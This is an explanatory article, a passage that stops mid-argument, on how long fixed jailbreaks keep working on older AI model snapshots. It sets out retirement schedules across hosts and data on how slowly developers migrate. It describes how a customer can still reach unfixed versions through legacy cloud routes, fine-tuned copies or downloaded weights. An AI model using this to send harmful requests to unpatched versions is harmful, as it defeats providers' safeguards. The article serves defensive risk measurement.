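# Old AI model versions that stay available after a safeguard fix: measuring and closing the exposure window

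## Background: model versions, safeguard fixes and exposure windows

An AI company that sells access to its language models usually offers several versions at once. Users and researchers keep finding ways around the models' safeguards, and the company often puts the fix in its next version while older ones stay available. The *exposure window* is the time during which such an attack still works on an older version after the company has fixed it in the current one. Its length depends on who still serves the old version, who still uses it, whether the fix reaches it, and when somebody shuts it down. It can have little to do with how good the fix is. Computer security researchers have studied a similar problem since at least the 1990s, in which patches exist but many users have not installed them, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

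### Model names, snapshots and pinning

Most businesses use a large model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. The model runs on the computers of a *host*, which may be the *provider* (the company that made the model) or a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. The customer never receives a copy of the model. A basic request contains the name of a model and a text for it to respond to. In OpenAI's example for new developers, the name is gpt-6-astra and the text asks for a one-sentence bedtime story about a unicorn. A customer can send the same text to an older model that is still available by changing only the name.

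Some of these names belong to a *snapshot*, a version of a model with fixed weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's responses). Others are *aliases*, names that the provider can point to a different snapshot. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists the alias gpt-5.5 and the snapshot gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. The snapshot behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* has four entries between May 5 and August 6, 2026 in which the company released or updated the snapshot behind the alias chat-latest. An application that used this alias throughout that period changed models several times without any change to its code.

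A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot and never changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its naming scheme between the two, and it describes the belief that the newer undated names follow the latest model as a "common misconception". The claude-sonnet-4-5 alias moves only among snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, so it will never move a developer to Sonnet 4.6.

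*Pinning* means naming a specific snapshot in an application so that its model does not change. OpenAI recommends it for applications in production, and warns that even snapshots from the same family can give different results. Anthropic's *Models overview* also recommended pinning in production in 2025, when the company typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. For example, an insurer's program might send claim letters to a model and expect a date, a policy number and an amount back in a set order. A new version that is better in nearly every way may still add a polite sentence at the top and break the program. With a pinned snapshot, the insurer can test the new version first and switch when it passes. Researchers also pin because they cannot repeat an experiment on a model that has since changed. However, a pinned application gets a safer version only when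 a developer changes the snapshot name.

### Jailbreaks and two kinds of fix

A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have stopped. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison gas when a user asks in plain English, but answers when the user writes the question in a simple cipher. The provider can train its next version on enciphered requests until that version refuses them too. This is a *model-level fix*, and it exists only in the versions trained with it. The old snapshot's weights are unchanged, so it still answers. Alternatively, the provider can put a classifier in front of the model. This is a separate program that decodes incoming text and blocks dangerous requests. A classifier is a *system-level fix* because it sits outside the weights, as do monitors and account rules. The provider can run the same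 classifier in front of both old and new versions.

Anthropic states in its documentation that the weights behind a given model name stay fixed, but that it can change the systems around them, including the safety classifiers. A snapshot from last year may therefore have better protection today than it did at release, or it may have no more than it started with. Users can't tell from the name whether the provider extended a new classifier to it.

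Security engineers call it *backporting* when they apply a fix first made for a newer version to an older one. Backporting a classifier fix may require only a change of settings. Backporting a model-level fix is harder, because retraining the old model produces new weights and therefore a new snapshot. Anthropic gives each updated version a new name, so a customer who pinned the old name would have to switch to the new name even to get a repaired copy of the same model.

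### The window of exposure in ordinary software

Bruce Schneier (2000) introduced the idea of a window in *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter on computer security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker do something a system's owner would not allow, and a *patch* is the vendor's correction. Schneier's window stays open until the vendor has issued the patch and the user has installed it. He divided it into five phases: before anyone finds the flaw, after discovery, after announcement, after somebody publishes an automatic tool for exploiting it, and after the patch. If risk is plotted against time, the quantity to reduce is the area under the curve, so a small risk that lasts for years can count for as much as a large one that lasts a week. The curve never quite reaches zero, because some people never install the patch. Schneier's example was a series of credit card thefts in early 2000,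 which used a flaw in Microsoft's web server that the company had patched a year and a half earlier.

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, checked the shape of the curve against records. They counted confirmed intrusions from 1996 to 1999 for the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents at the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of break-ins. One was phf, a directory-lookup program that came with two popular web servers and let an attacker run commands by requesting a web address. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on February 5, 1996, and instructions for correcting it were out within weeks. The first attack script appeared in June. Reported intrusions did not climb much until August, six months after the correction, and they continued until November 1998. The shortest of the three cases involved BIND, software that translates internet names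 into addresses. Intrusions through it continued for six months, even though one would expect professionals to maintain it.

The three authors acknowledge that these counts include only victims who chose to report, and that people stop reporting an attack once it is old news, so the intrusions may have continued for longer than the counts show. The order of events is more certain. In all three cases, a patch was available at least a month before the reported intrusions, and installing it would have prevented almost all of them.

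Break-in counts leave out the machines that nobody attacked, so a better source on patch uptake is *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015). The paper follows 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten common programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Word and Adobe Reader, using records that Symantec's security software collected from 8.4 million Windows computers over five years. For each group of vulnerabilities fixed by a single update, it estimates a survival function *S(t)*, the share of vulnerable computers still unpatched at time *t*. Half the computers are patched when *S(t)* = 0.5, and 90% when *S(t)* = 0.1. Computers that dropped out of the data before patching are included up to the day they left, so their departure does not count as a patch.

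Nappa and colleagues found that the median time to patch half the vulnerable computers was 45 days, or 18 days on computers belonging to security analysts. Patching 90% of them took far longer. Chrome, the only one of the ten programs that had updated itself automatically throughout the study, took 15 days to reach half of its computers and 246 days to reach 90%. Word took 79 and 799 days, and only half of its updates reached 90% during the study. For vulnerabilities whose first exploit could be dated, the median share of computers with the patch on that day was at most 14%.

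An earlier study had found 97% of active copies of Chrome up to date within 21 days. The 246-day figure is much higher mainly because Nappa and colleagues also counted installed copies that hardly anyone opened. Their method could not detect when a user removed a program, so they counted some safe computers as vulnerable. More than half the computers they studied were in the United States, and all of them ran Windows and security software.

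The data are also more than ten years old. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives more recent figures for vulnerabilities that the US government's cybersecurity agency lists as already under attack. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The data come from more than 13,000 organizations, as CyberScoop reported. The new median is close to the older study's 45 only by coincidence, since the report covers organizations dealing with the most urgent flaws, while the older study covers mostly private computers and flaws of every kind. Both show a long tail of flaws that remain unfixed.

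Some of the delay is deliberate. Arbaugh and colleagues noted that cautious organizations test a patch before installing it, and thought this was right. Dumitraș (2015), a co-author of the Symantec study, describes a conflict between security and reliability, because an update should close the window quickly but also avoid breaking whatever depends on the old behavior. A developer who pins a model snapshot faces the same conflict and has chosen reliability, at least for a while.

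### The same stages on a hosted model

Most stages in the life of a software vulnerability have a counterpart on a model that customers reach through an API.

| Stage | Ordinary software | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | The vendor ships a program with a flaw | The provider releases a snapshot on which the jailbreak would work |
| Discovery | Someone finds the flaw | Someone finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards |
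| Disclosure | The finder tells the vendor or the public | The finder tells the provider or posts the prompt |
| Scripting | Someone writes a tool that carries out the attack | Someone shares a prompt that others can copy, or a program that writes variants of it |
| Correction | The vendor issues a patch | The provider trains a new version or changes a classifier |
| Uptake | Owners install the patch, machine by machine | Developers move their applications off the old snapshot; a new classifier needs no action from them |
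| Death | Few vulnerable machines remain | The fix covers the old version, or every host has stopped serving it |

Attackers can probably automate an attack on a model faster than one on conventional software. In the three CERT cases, intrusions rose sharply after somebody had automated the attack, which for phf happened four months after disclosure. A jailbreak that consists of a paragraph of text is effectively automated once anyone posts it. Other jailbreaks take skill and many attempts, and their use may still rise sharply only after somebody automates them.

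Software and hosted models differ most in how the exposure window closes. Schneier complained in 2000 that no central authority controls the size and shape of the window. A software vendor can publish a patch but cannot make users install it, which explains the 246 days that Chrome needed. A host, however, can withdraw an old model for every customer at once. On May 12, 2026, OpenAI removed the image models DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API, after which no application could call them there, even if its developer had pinned the model name.

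Hosts call this step *retirement*, and they usually announce it in advance. The announcement is the *deprecation*, and the time between announcement and retirement is the *notice period*. For instance, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records a notice of June 2, 2026 that three image models would leave the API on December 1. A *route* is one way of reaching one version, such as a snapshot on a particular cloud platform, and a retirement closes only the routes that the host itself controls. On those routes, the host decides how long the tail of the curve lasts, whereas a software vendor could only wait for it to shrink.

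How much the tail matters depends on who the attacker is. In *customer misuse*, the attacker is the model's own user, someone with an account who wants the poison gas recipe and can choose which version to ask. In an *attack on an application*, the attacker targets someone else's product and can't choose which version it runs on. Examples include typing a jailbreak into a shop's support chat and hiding instructions in a web page for a company's AI assistant to read.

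Suppose 100 applications ran on an old snapshot when the provider released a fixed version, and 95 of them have since moved. Exposure to attacks on applications has fallen by something like 95%, which is the kind of progress that patch statistics measure. The reduction is smaller if the remaining five applications are big or if attackers search for them. Attackers did search in one of the CERT cases, which involved a flaw in mail servers, and some of their scans covered several million addresses. The migration has not reduced exposure to customer misuse, because a misuser needs only one version that still answers, and the old snapshot does so regardless of how many applications use it.

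The forgotten copies that Nappa and colleagues found in ordinary software are a partial counterpart to this second situation. They showed that an attacker could attack a computer with a fully patched Flash player by sending a video file that opened in a different program with its own old Flash library. The patch on the main copy did not help, because the attacker could choose which copy to target. A customer of a hosted model can always choose the old version for as long as its name works. A provider that reports 95% of its traffic on the fixed version has therefore shown that applications are harder to attack, but not whether a determined customer can still get the recipe.

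## Listing every route to an old version

An estimate of the risk left after a fix has to start with a list of the routes to the old version that are still open, because a customer needs only one to misuse it. Hosts publish retirement dates only for the routes they run, each host uses its own terms, and some routes aren't in any published table.

The simplest inventory has one row for each version on each host. Each row records the host's exact name for the snapshot, its status, who may use it, when the host will retire it, and whether anyone can get access after that. Some hosts set different retirement dates for different regions, so one row may need to be split by region. It also helps to record when each row was last checked, because hosts change retirement dates, sometimes by months.

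The column for who may use a version matters because many hosts close an old snapshot to new customers but keep serving it to existing ones. A new customer then can't use the snapshot for customer misuse, but an existing customer, or someone who has stolen an existing customer's account, still can. Existing customers' applications also still run on the old snapshot, so anyone who can type into those applications can attack them as easily as before.

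### Status words

Hosts use the same few words for a model's status, with different meanings.

| Host | Normal service | Still works, on its way out | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active | Deprecated | Shutdown |
| Anthropic | Active, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
| Amazon Bedrock | Active | Legacy | End-of-Life |
| Microsoft Foundry | Preview, Generally Available, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
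| Google Cloud | Stable, Generally Available | Deprecated | Retired |

The label "Legacy" causes the most confusion because Anthropic and Bedrock use it differently. Anthropic no longer updates a Legacy model but hasn't yet decided to withdraw it. Bedrock has already closed a Legacy model to new customers and plans to retire it.

A script that builds the inventory can also misread the status of models on Microsoft Foundry, where Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies. Microsoft explains that the API uses "Deprecating" for models that the documentation calls Deprecated, and "Deprecated" for models that have been retired. A script that uses the documentation's meaning of "Deprecated" will therefore list retired models as still available. Microsoft recommends checking the retirement date as well, because the status can lag behind it.

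### Notice periods at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, and at least three months' notice for image models and specialized variants such as those for coding. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance concerns, so it can withdraw a dangerous version sooner.

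Customers do not always get the promised minimum notice. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 on December 11, exactly six months later. On October 14, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on January 14, 2027, three months later. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. An inventory should therefore take shutdown dates from the host's table, since a date calculated from the policy would have been three months too late for these models.

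The same table shows that models need not retire in release order. The GPT-5 snapshot (August 2025) closes together with o3 (April 2025). The two GPT-4o snapshots (August and November 2024) and the GPT-4o mini snapshot (July 2024) are older, but they stay open for another 34 days, until January 14. Anyone who assumes that every model older than GPT-5 has closed by the time GPT-5 does will miss these three.

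Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before publicly released models are retired. In autumn 2024, an earlier version promised at least six months and guaranteed that each new model would stay available until a set date at least a year after launch. A footnote allowed 60 days' notice only for the Claude 1 family, on the grounds that customers used those models much less than the newer ones.

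Anthropic began giving less notice before retiring models in the second half of 2025. It had given 181 days for Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3 in January 2025, and 189 days for Claude Opus 3 that June. The two Claude Sonnet 3.5 snapshots, deprecated on August 13, got 76 days, and Sonnet 3.7 got 114 in October. Every model deprecated since December 2025 with a set retirement date has had 60 to 62 days. Shorter notice closes the exposure window sooner, but it gives customers only about two months to test a replacement and move.

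A second change in the same document has the opposite effect. In 2024, Anthropic defined a deprecated model as one that was no longer available to new customers. It now defines one only as a model that still works but that it no longer recommends. Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on November 23, but someone who opens an account in December 2026 can use it until January 22, 2027, unless the company restricts access in a way the document doesn't mention.

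Anthropic also gives each active model an earliest possible retirement date. An inventory should not record this as the actual retirement date, because a model can stay active after it. Claude Haiku 4.5's date was October 15, 2026, and the model was still active at the end of November. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on June 9, 2026, but has given it no retirement date, not even an earliest one. The inventory should therefore list both models as "open, no end date".

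Google serves its Gemini models on two platforms, the Gemini API for developers and Google Cloud for businesses. Notice on the Gemini API varies widely. In 2026, Google gave 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 63 for the image generator Imagen 4, 15 for the video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3, and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On October 8, it announced that it had deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the second only eight weeks after its release, and that requests for either now went to a newer model.

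Redirecting an old name closes the route at once, even for developers who pinned it. But the name can still accept requests after the old version is gone, so a successful request is weak evidence that a route is open. The redirection seems to have applied only to the Gemini API. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google Cloud made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available on October 19. On November 16 it listed both old Flash models among the models customers could run at a discount in off-peak hours. Both versions were apparently still available on Google Cloud more than a month after the Gemini API had replaced them.

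The older Gemini 2.5 models show the opposite problem, where the host restricts a model without deprecating it. On September 18, 2026, Google limited these models on the Gemini API to people who had actively used them before, and said it would keep serving the models until further notice. A developer then asked on Google's forum, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, why the Gemini API had no shutdown date for that model when Google Cloud gave October 20, 2026. The developer had a fine-tuned copy running on Google Cloud and could not tell whether it was about to stop working. Google announced more deprecations on December 1, which appeared in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* two days later, so any row for a Gemini model needs a check made after that announcement.

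For Gemini models on its business platform, Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and it blocks new access one month before that date. The date can change. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was due to retire there on October 2, 2026, but on September 14 Google Cloud extended it to March 15, 2027. A risk estimate based on the original date would have ended the exposure window more than five months too early.

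### Cloud platforms with their own dates

Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns customers of its Bedrock platform that its lifecycle dates can differ from those of a model's maker and that only AWS's dates apply on Bedrock. In *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS promises to keep models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026 on the platform for at least twelve months, with at least the last six in the Legacy state. New customers can't use a Legacy model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity.

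After at least three months in that state, a model enters a stage called *public extended access*, in which active customers can use it until its final date. The model's maker sets the price for this stage, and AWS tells customers to expect it to be higher. A higher price gives a developer with millions of requests a month a good reason to move, but it is a much weaker deterrent to a customer who wants a handful of harmful answers.

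For models launched since September 7, AWS's *Model lifecycle* instead sets a Legacy period of six months for most and 45 days for the others, and it describes no paid extension. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, follows OpenAI's terms instead of a separate Bedrock policy. Those terms include the exception for safety, so the model's route on Bedrock should close at about the same time as OpenAI's.

For older models, the maker's retirement date and a cloud platform's can be very far apart, as the dates for eight Claude models show. The Bedrock column gives the last date scheduled for any listed region. The Google Cloud dates for the first six models come from Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*.

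| Model | Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | July 21, 2025 | November 27, 2026 | not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both snapshots) | October 28, 2025 | November 13, 2026 | February 19, 2026 |
| Claude 3 Opus | January 5, 2026 | not listed | August 1, 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2026 | November 13, 2026 | May 11, 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | February 19, 2026 | June 19, 2026 | July 5, 2026 |
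| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | November 27, 2026 | August 23, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | June 15, 2026 | May 31, 2026 | still deprecated in October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | June 15, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | still deprecated in October 2026 |

Claude 3 Sonnet was due to stay available in one Canadian region of Bedrock for sixteen months after Anthropic retired it. Most regions closed much earlier, so anyone who checked only the main American ones would have recorded the route as closed. Google Cloud kept four of the models available 81 to 136 days longer than Anthropic did. But it dropped Claude 3 Opus five months before Anthropic, and Bedrock's retirement date for Claude Opus 4 was two weeks before Anthropic's. Because the order varies, the only safe rule is to check every host.

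Bedrock also doesn't always keep to its promised minimum of six months in the Legacy state. The last regions for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku entered that state in October 2026 and had end dates in November, between 31 and 43 days later.

Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and bars new customers after 12 months. Only a subscription that has already deployed that version counts as an existing customer, so other subscriptions in the same organization don't get access. Once the model is retired, every request to it fails. Some model makers choose a shorter life, and Microsoft can order an emergency retirement if it finds a security or compliance problem.

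When a version retires, Microsoft automatically moves most ordinary deployments to a replacement. If a customer refuses the upgrade, the deployment stops working on the retirement date. Customers with reserved capacity must move to a replacement themselves. The old version becomes unavailable in all three cases, so a Microsoft retirement date is more reliable than a policy that depends on customers acting. Dates for preview models are less reliable because Microsoft sometimes extends them until a replacement is ready.

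Microsoft's retirement dates still differ from OpenAI's, with GPT-5 closing later and GPT-4o earlier. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule keeps GPT-5 available until February 6, 2027, which is 57 days after OpenAI closes it. GPT-4o was due to leave Microsoft on October 1, 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's date. The last route to GPT-4o is therefore through OpenAI, and the last route to GPT-5 is through Microsoft.

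Government clouds need their own rows in the list. These are separate data centers for public bodies and their contractors, and they often get new models late. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to stay in its US government cloud until October 14, 2027, a year after the retirement date in its commercial cloud and nine months after OpenAI's. Microsoft also names GPT-4.1 as the replacement for GPT-4o there. According to a May 2026 table in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to stay on Bedrock in the two US government regions until July 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic itself retired the model.

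Ordinary customers can't open accounts in these clouds, so a late date there adds little to customer misuse by the general public. It matters more for attacks on applications, because a government office that feeds letters or web pages from outsiders into an old model is exposed to whatever those outsiders write, and it may have no newer model to move to.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every host

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot from September 29, 2025, is a good worked example because Anthropic retired it only on November 30, 2026. Five days later, Anthropic's table listed it as "Retired", and a reader might have concluded that nobody could still reach the model.

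The first step is to find out which hosts that date covers. Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms it operates, which are its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, the Anthropic-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry. Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud have their own schedules. Amazon's and Google's clouds therefore each have two routes to the same model, with different retirement dates, so an entry that reads only "AWS" or "Google Cloud" is ambiguous.

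The second step is to look for the model under the name each host uses. Anthropic calls the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Bedrock adds "anthropic." to the start of that name and a version number to the end. Google Cloud puts the date after an @ sign, and Microsoft leaves the date out. Searching for only one exact name would miss some listings.

This was the position on December 5, 2026:

| Route | Status | Who may use it | Retirement date | Access after that date |
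|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Retired | Nobody | November 30, 2026 | None announced |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Retired | Nobody | November 30, 2026 | None announced |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Retired | Nobody | November 30, 2026 | None announced |
| Microsoft Foundry | Retired | Nobody | November 30 (Anthropic) or October 19 (Microsoft), 2026 | None announced |
| Amazon Bedrock, 31 listed regions | Legacy | Existing customers who stay active | April 8, 2027 | By private arrangement |
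| Amazon Bedrock, any other region | Check in that region | Depends on status | None announced | By private arrangement |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Deprecated | Probably existing customers only | Set by Google | Not known |

The Microsoft row has two dates because the sources disagree. Microsoft's June schedule gave October 19, while Anthropic lists Foundry among the platforms that follow Anthropic's date. Both dates have passed, so the disagreement no longer affects whether the route is open, but it leaves the length of the exposure window uncertain by six weeks.

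On Bedrock, the model entered the Legacy state on October 8. The paid extension starts on January 8, 2027, and the route closes on April 8, 129 days after Anthropic's date. AWS warns that its table covers only regions with an announced end date and that a model can stay active elsewhere. Its two US government regions are not among the 31 listed, so a careful inventory includes an open row for them until someone checks whether the model is still available there.

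Google's row has the least certain date. Google Cloud and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* both list Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated, and the Anthropic page refers customers to Google for the retirement date. Google Cloud kept almost every earlier Claude model available for about six months after deprecation, but only to existing customers. The one exception was Claude 3 Opus, which got a month. In early September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* did not yet mark Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated, so if Google follows its usual schedule, the route will stay open until at least March 2027.

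As of December 5, Anthropic had retired Sonnet 4.5, but existing customers of two of the largest cloud companies could still use it. If Anthropic had fixed a jailbreak only by training its newer models, the retirement would have closed four routes to the unfixed model and left at least two open.

### Checking that a row is right

Published tables become outdated and sometimes contradict each other. Google Cloud announced that it would shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku on July 5, 2026, but Anthropic's list of models on Google Cloud still described it as deprecated in October. Either Google postponed the shutdown or nobody updated the list. A reader can't tell which from the documents but could find out by sending the model a request.

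Most hosts let a program look up a model's status. OpenAI's list of available models has an optional field for the shutdown date. Bedrock reports the lifecycle state for each region, and Microsoft reports the dates for each deployment type. A script can collect this information daily and show when a host moves a date. An auditor running one would have caught the extension of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's shutdown date.

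The more direct test is to send a harmless request to the old model name. For a retired model, Anthropic's API returns error code 404 and Microsoft's returns 410. A normal answer is less conclusive, because a host such as Google may have redirected the name to another model. The tester should then check the model name in the response, if the host includes one.

Bedrock, Microsoft and Google Cloud all turn new customers away from old models while continuing to serve existing customers. An outside auditor who opens a new account, tries the old snapshot and gets an error has shown only that new customers can't use it. To test whether existing customers still can, the auditor needs help from the host or from a customer who already had access.

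### Routes that retirement tables leave out

OpenAI defines "shutdown" as the point at which a model stops accepting requests through its standard API. In some cases, a developer can keep using the model after the shutdown date by arranging *dedicated capacity* (computers reserved for that one customer) through OpenAI's sales team. AWS also makes an exception to its end dates for customers who have a private arrangement with the model's maker.

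Neither company's retirement table shows which customers have such deals or for which models, so an outsider can only write "unknown" in the last column and ask the provider. These customers are probably few, and the provider knows who they are, so customer misuse is easier to police than on an open API. But one customer may run an application that lets a great many users send prompts to the old model. Providers may also keep models after retiring them. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its past models and hopes to make them publicly available again, and it has kept Claude Opus 3 available to some users after its retirement.

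Fine-tuned versions are a larger gap. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a customer's own examples, such as an insurer's past claim letters. This produces new weights under a new name, so a search for the old snapshot's name can miss them. Because the new weights were trained from the old snapshot, they don't contain any fix that the provider trained into a later one.

Hosts treat fine-tuned versions differently. OpenAI shuts them down on the same day as the model they came from. It is also winding down its fine-tuning service, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. On Bedrock, a customer who fine-tuned a model before it became Legacy can still set up new deployments of that version during the Legacy period, but can't train another.

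Under its June schedule, Microsoft will retire the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on October 1, 2026, but customers can run versions fine-tuned from it for another year, until October 1, 2027. Existing customers can also keep training new versions until at least April 2027, so they could create a new model from the 2024 weights six months after the original is retired.

This route is probably not negligible. A Microsoft blog post by davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure model use) through fine-tuned versions of those two models. The post said customers could run them until March 31, 2027, and the later schedule added six months. Microsoft tells customers that it grants no extensions to retirement dates, but it evidently changes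 the dates itself.

Resellers are another route to old versions. T-Systems, a German IT company, sells access to models from several makers through one service, and its retirement dates can be earlier than the maker's. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gave November 30, 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic will not retire before June 9, 2027. T-Systems had already removed the model from its price plans, but customers who requested it by name could still use it until the retirement date. A price list or menu of models therefore doesn't reliably show which models a service will accept.

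If a reseller stops selling an old model before its maker does, this does little to prevent customer misuse, because the maker still sells the same model to anyone. Stopping later than the maker would do more harm, but this is only possible if the reseller runs the model on its own computers rather than passing requests to the maker's API. The inventory should therefore record who runs the model behind each reseller. The question of who runs a model also comes up within a single catalog. In June 2026, Microsoft Foundry listed DeepSeek-V3.1 twice, once as sold by Microsoft and once through a partner, Fireworks, with retirement dates twelve days apart.

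Some services also pass certain requests to an older model automatically, so a customer may reach an old version without having asked for it.

People can keep using a retired model if its maker has released the weights for download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B left Bedrock on July 7, 2026, and Microsoft had scheduled it to leave Foundry on June 13. Anyone who saved the files can still run it on rented computers. The maker can publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one, but it can't recall the copies or put a new classifier in front of them. Retiring the model from a cloud platform still protects the applications that ran on it there if their developers switch to a safer model. For customer misuse, the inventory should give a downloadable model one permanent row, with "anyone who has a copy" under who may use it and "never" as its retirement date.

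## Measuring how quickly customers leave an old version

The number of applications still running on an old version depends on how soon developers migrate, which the list of open routes doesn't show. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) used data from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, to estimate that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the model had shut down. If most customers behave like that, the exposure window closes when the old version is retired, and voluntary migration does little to shorten it.

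### How Kim found and checked the migrations

Each saved change to a project on GitHub is a *commit*, with a date and a short message from the developer describing the change. Kim ran 22 searches for messages that combined the name of a retired model or service with a word such as "deprecated", "migrate" or "model_not_found". The searches covered 2024 to September 2026 and returned 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects.

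Kim then matched the commits to a table of 46 retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using dates from the companies' pages. A commit counted only if its message had a verb such as "replace" or "upgrade" and it was made no earlier than 30 days before the company announced the retirement. Kim also removed the third of candidate commits that moved a project from an older model to the retired one. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down.

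Two graduate researchers from Kim's group independently labeled a sample of 300 commits. They agreed closely on most points and judged only 62% of the commits to be migrations away from the retired model. The rest mostly updated lists of models or documentation, or mentioned the model for unrelated reasons. These false matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so the raw figures overstated how promptly developers migrated.

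Kim corrected for this by weighting the commits by the share that coders judged to be genuine migrations. Of every 100 Google commits, 47 came after shutdown and 53 before. The coders judged 48% of the later commits genuine but only 24% of the earlier ones, which leaves about 23 late migrations and 13 early ones. This raises the share of migrations after shutdown from 47% to 64%. Across all three companies, the same correction raised the late share from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

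The median migration came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the late migrations, those made after shutdown, 9% came within a week and 55% within three months. Popular projects were late as often as obscure ones. The 85 projects that went through two or more retirements were late 73% of the time in both the first and later ones, although they migrated sooner in the later ones.

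The size of a migration rarely explains the delay. A typical one changed two files and added 14 lines. In 94% of cases the developer edited source code and not just configuration or documentation files, which Kim takes to mean that the model's name was written into the program. That figure is probably too high for applications in general, because a developer who keeps the name in a setting on a hosting service can change it without making a commit. Migrations of fine-tuned applications were larger, with a median of 14 files changed and 693 lines added, because the developer also had to replace the tuned model.

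### Longer notice and late migration

Kim also compared retirements with different notice periods. The shares below are raw, before the correction for false matches.

| Retired model or service | Notice (days) | Matched commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
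| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim fitted the logistic regression ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*N*), where *p* is the probability that a migration comes after shutdown and *N* is the notice in days. The slope *b* was −1.36 after weighting, so tripling the notice multiplies the odds of a late migration by 3 to the power −1.36, or about 0.22. Kim's corrected share of late migrations was 89% for Anthropic's models. If that is the share at 60 days' notice, the slope implies about 64% at 180 days and 41% at a year.

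The Assistants API did much better than 41%, but it is a poor guide to how quickly customers would leave a model after a year's notice. It was a service for building chat assistants, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. They also had less reason to stay, because OpenAI told them it would add no features or models to the service before the shutdown, according to an email that a customer of the software company Zoho posted under the title *Deprecation Notice*. Developers could also keep using the same old model through OpenAI's newer interface, so leaving the Assistants API early did not necessarily reduce exposure.

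The pattern is much weaker without the Assistants API. The four retirements with about six months' notice range from 59% to 97%, and the rank correlation between notice and lateness across the other eleven rows is only about −0.3. Anthropic gave all the notices under 179 days and OpenAI gave all the longer ones, so the table can't separate the effect of notice from differences between the two companies' customers. Longer notice probably gets more developers to move in time, but the regression isn't a reliable way to predict how many. Kim collected the data before October 23, 2026, when OpenAI was due to shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models after 184 days' notice. Repeating the search for those models would be a good test.

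### Do customers really stay until requests fail?

Migrating after shutdown doesn't reduce exposure on that route, because the old model is already unavailable there. Kim's 39 days therefore measure how long applications stayed broken or unrepaired, and an estimate of the exposure window shouldn't include them. Taken at face value, the study implies that more than four in five applications stay exposed for the whole notice period. There are several reasons to doubt that this holds for customers in general.

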